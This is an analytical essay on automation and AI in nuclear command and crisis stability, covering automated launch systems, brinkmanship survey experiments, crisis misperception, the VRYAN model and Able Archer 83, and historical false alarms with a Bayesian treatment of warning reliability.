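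O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that the new weapons have changed less than claimed. On a long flight, Russia's hypersonic glider, Avangard, is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so the US president would have more time to move to safety or order a response. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could surprise Washington, but that was already true during the Cold War.

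Even if warning times had collapsed, O'Brien doubts that a machine would cope. Lowther and McGiffin mention AI's mastery of the board game Go, but in Go both players can see every piece. In a nuclear crisis, the enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the satellites and communications networks the system relied on. A machine that launched whenever its data became strange would be very dangerous, but one built to tolerate such data might be no quicker or surer than the people it replaced.

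O'Brien would let machines help analyze intelligence but leave the launch decision to people, who can be held responsible for it. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship, the Aleksandrovsk, at a nuclear storage base and later unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until January 1963. Software that made the connection in time could have helped Washington during the Cuban missile crisis.

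There are also simpler ways to make retaliation certain. Missile submarines at sea would survive an attack on Washington, and the president could leave their captains sealed instructions, as British prime ministers do. O'Brien also suggests mobile command posts and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, US commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions. Such arrangements have their own dangers, since an officer might misjudge the situation, but they solve the same problem without leaving the decision to a machine.

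O'Brien's argument against automated launch is the stronger one for the United States. Lowther and McGiffin show that the president might die or lose contact before giving an order, but this is a reason to prepare successors and protect submarines rather than to automate launch. A country with few surviving weapons and one indispensable leader would find automation more attractive.

### North Korea's law and Russia's torpedo

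A law passed by North Korea's parliament in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance.

The law does not mention AI or explain what "automatically" means. The word could refer to a machine, but it more likely refers to standing orders to officers. A machine would need reliable sensors, and Ryabikhin writes that only Russia and the United States have full-scale systems for warning of ballistic missiles. South Korea has also openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war, which gives Pyongyang an obvious reason to publish a warning that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

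The law's condition for launch is looser than Perimeter's, whether officers or a machine would carry out the launch. It does not require a nuclear explosion or the leader's death, so a conventional attack on a headquarters might be enough. If officers are to launch the weapons, they would also have to judge whether radio silence means that Kim is dead or that the equipment has failed.

O'Brien describes Poseidon, the Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, as a fast, deep-diving weapon with intercontinental range, meant to evade missile defences and explode off a coastal city or port. Reports suggest that a human crew would launch it and that it would then navigate by itself. If so, the automation would not trigger nuclear use, because it would take over only after a person had decided to launch, as with a self-guided missile.

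The weapon differs from a missile in how long it takes to reach its target. At 100 kilometres an hour, a voyage of 8,000 kilometres would take more than three days. The war could end in that time, and a leader who wanted to recall the weapon might be unable to, because radio signals travel badly through deep water. An intercontinental ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, but it lands in about half an hour. A long voyage also gives the guidance software more opportunities to fail, for example by taking the weapon to the wrong coast. Such an error would change who died in the nuclear attack, but people would still have ordered it.

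### Why a leader might want to give up control

Perimeter and the American proposal were meant to ensure retaliation. A government might also automate its forces to get its way in a dispute. The reasoning goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked how a state could use a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. If both sides can retaliate, a leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited territorial gain is hard to believe, because carrying out the threat could destroy the leader's own country.

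Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, deliberately raising a risk that both sides share. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell the example of two mountaineers tied together. One climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but can move towards the edge, where either might slip. The other may then give in to avoid an accident.

This could work because making an uncertain threat slightly more believable can be enough to make a state back down. Suppose the threatened state gains B by resisting, loses L if nuclear weapons hit it, and thinks resistance would bring such an attack with probability p. Resisting is worthwhile only if B is greater than p × L. If L is a hundred times B, the state should back down once p exceeds 1 per cent.

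Leaders can make a nuclear threat more believable by removing their option to retreat. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Political scientists call this tying one's hands. Leaders can do it partially by making public promises, putting forces on high alert or giving junior commanders authority to fire, but someone must still choose to launch. An automated system would remove that choice, because the computer would follow its program even if the result was the destruction of its own country.

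Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that the other side must think there is at least some chance that the automated launch system exists and is switched on. A state could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly or warn its rival in private. It could also bluff by announcing full automation while secretly keeping an override. If the bluff worked, the state's leader would gain the advantage without giving up control. But the rival could not tell a bluff from a real system, and a state that had seen through one bluff might ignore a later warning about a real system.

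Many scholars doubt that nuclear threats achieve much beyond self-defence. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom both papers cite, found little evidence that nuclear blackmail works. A small episode in 2025 offers some support for their finding. After Donald Trump demanded that Russia end its war against Ukraine within ten days, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand. According to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025), Trump responded by ordering two submarines to "appropriate regions". Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025) reports that the Kremlin described President Putin's position as the definitive one. Medvedev had no power to activate the system, so the exchange is weak evidence about how a threat would fare if it came from someone who had that power.

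### Testing automated threats on the British public and MPs

No state has openly tried to coerce another with an automated nuclear system, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin, still in power, threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO action. Both versions said British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the automated version added that the system was on.

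The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 British adults. All of them began with a scenario in which Putin warned NATO not to cross a line but did not mention nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report in the 2025 version of the paper that 35 per cent then thought Russia was more likely than not to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, 56 per cent thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Much of the effect therefore came from making the nuclear threat explicit, not from automating it.

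On average, participants who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They also put the chance of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 points higher. In the automated group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent in the other group. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected the automated version to make Russia look more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on any of these, possibly because any explicit threat had already pushed opinion close to its limit.

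Still, 42 to 47 per cent of the participants supported defying Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some felt bound by NATO's promise to defend Estonia and others thought Russia was bluffing. People did more than weigh a small gain against an enormous loss, the calculation assumed in brinkmanship theory.

A second study, in February 2024, repeated the experiment with about 1,060 adults. It left out the sentences that specified whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might have an override. Automation still made the threat more credible. The difference in willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

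The third study surveyed 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024, and each read both versions in random order. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both, and automation did not significantly change their estimate of the risk of an accident. But support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower, or roughly ten MPs, when the threat was automated.

Oddly, the MPs became more cautious even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, which nobody can bargain with, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The study did not test either explanation.

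The public studies are good evidence that automation can make a threat sound more credible, but the evidence that it would change what governments do is much weaker. The participants faced no danger and had no advisers or allies to consult, and most MPs are not nuclear experts. Seeing both versions may have led the MPs to exaggerate the difference between them. Above all, the text told participants that the automated system was real and active, which a government would find hardest to establish in a crisis.

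The studies also measured only how the threatened side reacted. A leader considering such a system would have to accept the risk of it firing by mistake, and the results for MPs suggest that the benefit could be modest. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz stress that this use of automation would be offensive, unlike Perimeter. It would also be more dangerous, because a conventional air strike, or a radar error that looked like one, could set off a nuclear launch.

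### Whose decision an automatic launch would be

Suppose that a leader switches on a fully automatic system and, two days later, it launches in response to a false radar reading. Because people built the machine, wrote its rules and turned it on, they would be responsible for the launch, and one could call it a delayed human decision. But being responsible for an event is different from setting it off. A soldier who lays a landmine is responsible for the death it causes, though the victim's footstep sets off the mine.

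Calling every automated launch a human decision because people built the machine would also make it true by definition that AI only enables nuclear use. The claim is more informative if the machine counts as the trigger whenever no person can still decide whether to launch after the machine's reading. It then becomes a prediction that governments will always leave someone that decision, which a government could prove wrong by building a system that doesn't.

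By this standard, Poseidon does not contradict the claim, and neither does Perimeter if Yarynich is right about the officer in the bunker. If Blair is right that the team only carried out procedures, then even without modern AI the Soviet Union had already built a machine that could be a trigger. The system in the Estonia scenario would clearly be such a machine. It would have caused a nuclear war by working as its owner intended, so better sensors alone would not make it safe.

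Political rivalry matters just as much when launch is automated, because a leader would have little reason to switch on such a system except against a feared enemy. Fewer crises would therefore reduce most of the danger from automated launch too. Only a system left on in peacetime would add much to T, the risk that exists without a crisis.

Kimball notes that governments that promise human control have not agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means. A leader who had personally switched on an automatic system could claim to have kept that promise, even if nobody could then stop it from launching.

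## How crisis signals are misread and what AI changes

Automated launch is an extreme way to make a threat believable. Governments more often rely on ordinary signals, which are statements or acts meant to show a rival what they intend or are willing to do. A rival that misreads these signals may form a wrong belief about the other state's intentions, capabilities or actions. Such a misperception can push a crisis towards war even if neither government wants one.

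### Why some signals are more believable

A government in a crisis can make public or private statements, raise the alert level of its forces, deploy ships and aircraft, or use limited force, such as bombing an empty airfield. Statements can be very precise, but a leader who is bluffing can make the same statement as one who is serious.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in the 1990s how leaders get around this problem. A signal is believable if it puts a greater burden on the sender than a bluffer would accept. The burden can come at once, as when a country mobilises its army, or only if the leader backs down. As Schwartz and Horowitz note, a public threat makes it harder for a leader to back down because failing to carry it out damages the leader's reputation at home.

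As an invented example, suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival would fight. If the rival gives a stern speech that any leader would give, the estimate stays at 30 per cent. Now suppose the rival sends a crewed warship into disputed waters. If 90 per cent of leaders willing to fight would do this, but only 20 per cent of bluffers would, the chance that the rival would fight rises to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 66 per cent.

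Many costly signals, such as moving missiles out of their bases, prove that a government is serious but would also help it attack. A rival may correctly conclude that the government is willing to fight, but wrongly assume that it is about to attack.

### How suspicion becomes a spiral

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new evidence into what they already believe. If leaders think a rival is hostile, they take its threats as confirmation and its concessions as tricks. They also tend to see the rival as more coordinated than it is, so they mistake accidents and local commanders' decisions for parts of a plan.

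In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders often saw separate events as parts of a single hostile US plan. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015, describes a speech by the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov. He listed a delayed arms treaty, a NATO decision on missiles, alleged interference in Afghanistan and a naval build-up in the Persian Gulf, and called them "interconnected elements of an aggressive US policy". In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Soviet officials reportedly concluded that Washington had engineered the incident to ensure that its new missiles would go to Europe.

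American analysts made a different mistake in 1984, when they dismissed Soviet statements about the danger of war as propaganda in two intelligence estimates. The board warned against "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an adversary thinks as we do. The analysts knew that the United States was not going to start a world war, and they could easily assume that Moscow knew this too.

Misperception turns a security dilemma into a spiral. According to Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the dilemma most strongly. The state that armed first does not realise it has threatened anyone, so it sees its rival's response as unprovoked aggression and arms further.

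Reassurance is sometimes the wrong response, however. Some rivals are aggressive, as Germany was in the 1930s, and concessions may encourage them. A government can also misperceive a rival by mistaking its aggression for fear.

### What AI changes for the sender

When a crewed ship enters disputed waters, the other side can usually assume that someone ordered it to. An autonomous vessel might enter because of a navigation rule or a software fault. Suppose, in the earlier example, that half of all such vessels would have entered regardless of what their government wanted. Seeing one would then raise the estimated chance that the rival would fight from 30 per cent to only about 40, instead of 66. A government that makes this adjustment may miss a deliberate warning. But Jervis would expect governments to see a plan behind everything a rival does, which may lead them to treat a malfunction as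 a threat.

People also cause confusion about whether an act was deliberate. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane flew into Soviet airspace because its pilot was lost. Uncertainty about whether a provocation was deliberate can also be useful, since a government that wants to back down could blame a machine.

Sending uncrewed vehicles also signals less resolve, because a bluffer has less to lose. If 70 per cent of bluffers would send an uncrewed vessel but only 20 per cent would send a crewed one, the arrival of an uncrewed vessel raises the estimated chance that the sender is resolved to only about 36 per cent. But losing a machine also creates less pressure to retaliate. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off an air strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Drones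 may therefore make early clashes safer, but a government whose drones fail to impress its rival may turn to something more threatening.

The two sides may also disagree about how serious an act is. The American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from minor crises to all-out nuclear war. Johnson argues that AI adds new rungs, and that each state may think the other is on a different one. For instance, there is no agreement on whether corrupting the data behind a rival's military AI is closer to spying or to an armed attack.

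Software capabilities are also hard to demonstrate. A country can test a missile publicly and its rivals will still be unable to stop it. But if it shows that its software can break into a rival's command network, the rival can look for the flaw and repair it. Keeping the capability secret preserves it but deters nobody, and the rival may start a fight it would have avoided if it had known about the capability. AI that helps commanders plan is safer to show, but a demonstration proves little because the country could have staged it.

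### What AI changes for the receiver

Software can count the aircraft at a base from satellite images, but judging whether they are there to attack or to deter an attack is much harder. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI works best where data are plentiful and people agree on the goal. Both conditions are usually missing in war, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expected AI to make human judgement more important.

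Language models have improved greatly since then, and they can now read a rival's speeches and military doctrine and suggest several motives for a deployment. But there have still been too few nuclear crises to test their answers against. The rival may also be hiding its plans, or may not have decided what to do, and a more capable model cannot fully solve either problem.

People must also decide what a system should treat as a sign of attack. An essay from CISS, a research institute in Islamabad, describes a hypothetical case in which hackers use AI to probe the suppliers of an Indian nuclear power plant. India's AI detects a foreign system probing a nuclear facility and raises an alarm because it cannot distinguish interest in a civilian contractor from an attempt to disable nuclear command. The scenario assumes that officials would make few checks of their own. The Arms Control Association's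 *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns more generally that AI could create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, even when that information comes from systems with no obvious connection to nuclear weapons.

Rivals may also build different ideas of deterrence into their systems. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, compares Russian and Western thinking. In English, deterring someone means threatening a response to stop them from acting. The Russian word *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and can include taking the initiative. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also aims to keep an enemy uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, whereas Western governments prefer more transparency.

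Western analysts have already misread Russia by assuming it shares their logic. Some thought it wanted low-yield nuclear weapons to exploit a gap in the American arsenal, leaving Washington to choose between giving in and responding with a much larger weapon. Zatsepina cites specialists who find no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. In their view, Russia wants flexibility in a regional war and expects the United States to hold back because it has less at stake.

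Suppose Russia moved nuclear missiles out of their bases early in a war with a NATO country. Russian software might classify the move as a way to stop the war from spreading, while NATO's might classify it as preparation for a strike. If NATO then dispersed its aircraft for safety, the Russian system might report that an attack was coming, even though both systems were working as designed.

This argument is conceptual, and Zatsepina makes no claims about how any existing Russian system works. Human analysts can make the same mistake, and analysts who understood Russian doctrine could tell an AI about it. AI makes the problem worse mainly when it hides an assumption from the officials who rely on its output.

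### Deception and catalytic war

An adversary can also cause misperception on purpose. Russian military writers use the term "reflexive control" for shaping what opponents perceive so that they choose what Russia wants. An adversary who knew which signs an AI system was built to detect could produce them to cause a false alarm, or avoid them to hide a real attack.

A third party might try to make two other countries fight. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) revives the Cold War term "catalytic" for a nuclear war that an outsider provokes. The original fear was that a small nuclear power would draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a war. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear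 state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false.

A written article was enough to fool a minister, and fabricated images circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. With AI, a forger could also produce several fakes that support one another, such as a video of a general ordering an attack, a recording of a phone call and a matching satellite image. Officials might mistake these for independent evidence. Fakes also make real evidence easier to dismiss, so a leader might ignore a genuine video message offering a ceasefire.

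A more direct method is to interfere with a country's data. In a scenario Johnson describes, an outsider hacks a state's early-warning system, and the state blames its main rival and mistakes the hack for the start of an attack. This is probably beyond most terrorist groups, although AI may make it easier. For any of these plots to cause a nuclear war, the victim would also have to blame the wrong country and act before finding out the truth. That is much more likely between states that already expect the worst of each other and have no trusted way to talk.

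### The VRYAN model and Able Archer 83

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began using a computer model to estimate whether the United States might be tempted to attack. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Historians often call the wider intelligence project RYaN.

According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model went into service in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted pieces of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new information, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. Nothing in the board's description suggests that the model used machine learning.

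The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against that. The experts thought that a score of 60 was enough to be safe from an American first strike, and that 70 would leave a comfortable margin. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The declassified text contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that Moscow would have attacked first within weeks of reaching that point. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had made plans based on the model, although the Politburo reportedly received its results every month.

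The KGB also needed information from abroad. In May 1981 its head, Yuri Andropov, told a conference of officers that the new US administration was preparing for war. KGB officers in NATO countries began looking for signs of a coming attack, and from February 1983 they had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a later KGB catalogue of 292 such signs, many of them to be watched for in and around Washington offices, including in the White House car park. Other signs included blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

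KGB officers in London doubted that an attack was coming but sent what headquarters wanted. In March 1984 they forwarded a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable. Headquarters also praised them for reporting a local campaign for blood donors. The reports usually lacked context and did not name their sources. The board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the leaders' fears led to more reports, which added to those fears.

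From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise used new communication procedures and moved imaginary forces through several stages of alert, whereas earlier exercises had kept them at general alert throughout. Soviet war plans had long assumed that NATO might use a large exercise to hide a real attack.

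The timing was also bad because Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners thought these missiles would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missiles had a range of 1,800 kilometres and could not reach Moscow from their planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources believed the range was 2,500 kilometres.

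The board reports that Soviet and allied forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in previous years. Soviet air units suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces went on 30-minute readiness around the clock. American officers noticed some of this activity but did not raise their own alert level. The board thought the officers had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what such Soviet moves might mean.

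The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, though it could not tell how much. It concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", but acknowledged that US intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

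### How close the Soviet Union came to attacking

The historian Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that there was no near-war. Most accounts of a near-war rely, directly or indirectly, on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram, sent on 8 or 9 November, about American bases, but historians have not found a copy in the archives they can use.

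Miles drew on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Their spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo discussed only domestic matters when it met on 15 November, though it had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention. Miles also dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons, which would have been the worst moment to relax if anyone had expected a real attack. The board says only that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November.

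This evidence has gaps too. The KGB's archives remain closed, retired Soviet officials may have wanted to look calm in hindsight, and East German officers may not have shared the beliefs of Soviet air commanders. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that published many of the American documents, notes that few Soviet sources exist. It also quotes Ustinov's warning, just after the exercise, that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish" from preparations for an attack. When more US documents appeared in 2021, War on the Rocks noted a new round of headlines declaring that the war scare had been real.

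Both accounts can be partly right. Some Soviet commanders probably took precautions in case the exercise was a cover for an attack, but there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders expected one or considered striking first. Miles's records are better evidence on that question than the board's inferences from military movements.

### Whether the software caused the fear

Blank (2021) writes in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* that the superpowers came close to war "largely because" the Soviet Union relied on software with false assumptions. The dates do not support this very well. The score of 45 and the London reports on missiles and blood donors come from 1984, after the exercise. Miles writes that the KGB settled its list of 292 signs only in 1986, and that in 1983 the project was still research that intelligence officials did not consider reliable. But the board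 says the model was running from 1979. Miles and the board may be describing different parts of the project, since the board's model compared the strength of two countries, while Miles's documents mostly concern a system for analysing signs of attack.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, and most of their fear would probably have remained without the computer. They remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941, and the United States was planning accurate new missiles that could destroy Soviet silos. In October 1980 Soviet military intelligence was already describing an American nuclear directive as preparation for a pre-emptive strike.

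The model's main weakness was the assumption, made by KGB analysts before they ran it, that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead. It could measure the Soviet Union's relative decline, which was real, but not test whether that decline made an attack more likely. Expressing the result as a score may have made the assumption look like a fact. The board suspected that this appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, but it also wrote that the model's influence on the Politburo "is not clear". VRYAN may have strengthened an existing fear, which would make it an enabler at most.

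### When better analysis could help

AI might also have corrected some of these mistakes. Chatham House argues that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent escalation if governments understood the risks better. Zatsepina lists other proposals, such as using AI to explore a rival's motives and red lines, train leaders for crises and help verify arms control agreements.

In 1983, software could have traced an alarming report back to a newspaper, or compared Able Archer with earlier exercises. It could also have helped Washington. The board found that American double agents had revealed a change in what Soviet-bloc spies were looking for, but nobody had connected this to the official list of warning signs.

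The board also wanted analysts to present several explanations, each with its probability and the harm that could result from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose they had put the chance that Soviet fear was genuine at only 20 per cent. Taking it seriously by mistake might have meant needlessly toning down an exercise, a harm scored as 1, while dismissing it by mistake might have raised the risk of war, a harm scored as 100. The expected harm would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for taking it seriously and 0.2 × 100 = 20 for dismissing it. An AI system could update such comparisons as new evidence arrived.

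But the same reasoning could have led Moscow to prepare for an American attack even if one was unlikely, because missing a real attack would have been so disastrous. This reasoning makes a crisis safer only when it leads to precautions that do not threaten the other side, such as toning down an exercise rather than taking nuclear weapons out of storage.

Zatsepina thinks that AI could stabilise a crisis only with transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which rivals rarely have, and concludes that it is more likely to do harm. Those conditions seem too strict for analysis that a government does for its own use. Rupp's reports from NATO reassured East Germany even though the two sides did not trust each other. Good information and superiors willing to accept it mattered more. The KGB officers in London had a fairly accurate view of the West, but headquarters kept asking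 for signs of war and praised them for finding some. An AI system would be no more useful than those officers' reports if its users rewarded it for finding signs of war.

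## False warnings, short decision times and machine advice

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer 83, a Soviet computer falsely reported an American missile attack. It reported one missile and, within minutes, five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. He told the higher command centre that the alarm was false, but was "only 50/50" about it, according to an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

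The cause was probably sunlight, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellite on duty viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle, which normally weakened the background light. That night the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun lined up, and high clouds seem to have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. As more clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches.

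Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the satellite picture did not show a launch. Petrov also knew that the system was new, and expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Soviet ground radar did not confirm the launches either, but it could only have detected missiles well after launch, so the lack of confirmation meant little in the first minutes.

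Many accounts, including one by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, assume that a different report from Petrov could easily have led to nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically, and several command centres would have assessed it. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order until the top leaders had sent a "preliminary command". Even then, the leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

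Podvig's account is more convincing because it follows the Soviet procedure step by step, although few documents on Soviet incidents are available. It suggests that the main protection was a plan that did not depend on launching before the first warheads landed. Since 2020, Russia's published policy has allowed nuclear use if there is "reliable data" of a missile launch. Podvig thinks the procedure has probably changed little. If it has changed more than he thinks, the next false alarm could be more dangerous.

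### What ended the other false alarms

On 9 November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that staff were sceptical from the start because tensions were low, and that radar sites reported no attack.

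A faulty 46-cent chip apparently caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages listing "000" missiles launched, and the chip seems to have changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines after their command received reports of 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Commanders called off the alert because satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) also retells an account by Robert Gates, later US defense secretary, of one alarm from this period. In Gates's account, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told of 2,200 incoming missiles and was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches.

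In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that was larger than any previously launched from its site. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising a launch. Podvig doubts this, partly because there is evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin only after the incident. The rocket was heading towards the North Pole, and by all accounts the alarm passed before anyone issued the preliminary command.

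In a less famous error in the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig thinks worse incidents were avoided partly because operators knew well that Soviet warning systems were unreliable.

### Why the same alarm means more in a crisis

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an alarm's meaning depends on what people already expected. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. On a calm day, the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is:

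(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

Ten million calm days would include 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real.

Now suppose a crisis has raised the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100. Over ten thousand such days, the same machine would detect 99 attacks and raise about one false alarm, so about 99 per cent of its alarms would be real. An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis because an attack is more likely, even though the machine is no more accurate.

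The table extends the example to a system with a tenth as many false alarms, and to a case where a second, independent and equally accurate sensor detects nothing.

| What happens | Chance of a real attack, calm day | Chance of a real attack, crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| The original system sounds an alarm | 9% | 99% |
| A system with a tenth as many false alarms sounds one | 50% | 99.9% |
| The original system sounds an alarm but the second sensor detects nothing | 0.1% | 50% |

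The second row shows that a better system deserves more trust, including on the rare occasions when it is wrong. The third row helps explain why the American alarms ended safely. If radar detects nothing after an alarm in calm conditions, the alarm is almost certainly false, but in a severe crisis the same radar result would leave the odds of a real attack about even.

A leader's estimate of the danger before the alarm can also be wrong. If the real chance of attack in the crisis was 1 in 10,000, an alarm from the original system would mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack. A leader who had put the danger at 1 in 100 would be 99 per cent sure of an attack. The VRYAN model may have encouraged Soviet leaders to fear an attack, and leaders who did could have made this mistake even if they knew exactly how often their satellites failed.

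People are also bad at this kind of reasoning. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, writes that overconfident people tend to neglect the base rate, which here is how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. They might hear that a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and conclude that any alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real.

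### How much time a leader has

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but the leader has only part of that time to decide whether to launch. According to the National Security Archive, early American radars gave about 15 minutes of warning, and later satellites gave 25 to 30. One radar system gave only three to seven minutes of warning for missiles from submarines near the coast. Officers use some of the warning time to assess the alarm and reach the leader, and the launch order must arrive before the warheads do. In Gates's account, the president would have had three to seven minutes to decide.

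Manoeuvring weapons such as boost-glide vehicles can shorten this time further. AI adds pressure mainly by speeding up conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in a US Army corps, using the Maven targeting software, performed about as well as a cell with more than 2,000 support staff had during the invasion of Iraq. Horowitz suggests that governments may come to fear losing a war before they have time to consider using nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to launch.

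There are reasons to doubt that they would. Horowitz notes that nuclear war plans already assume that the conventional war is going badly and that time is short. A government can also choose to wait. Podvig cites an estimate in a Soviet document that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If that is enough to deter an enemy, the government does not need to decide in six minutes. Short flight times are most dangerous for states that plan to launch before the warheads land.

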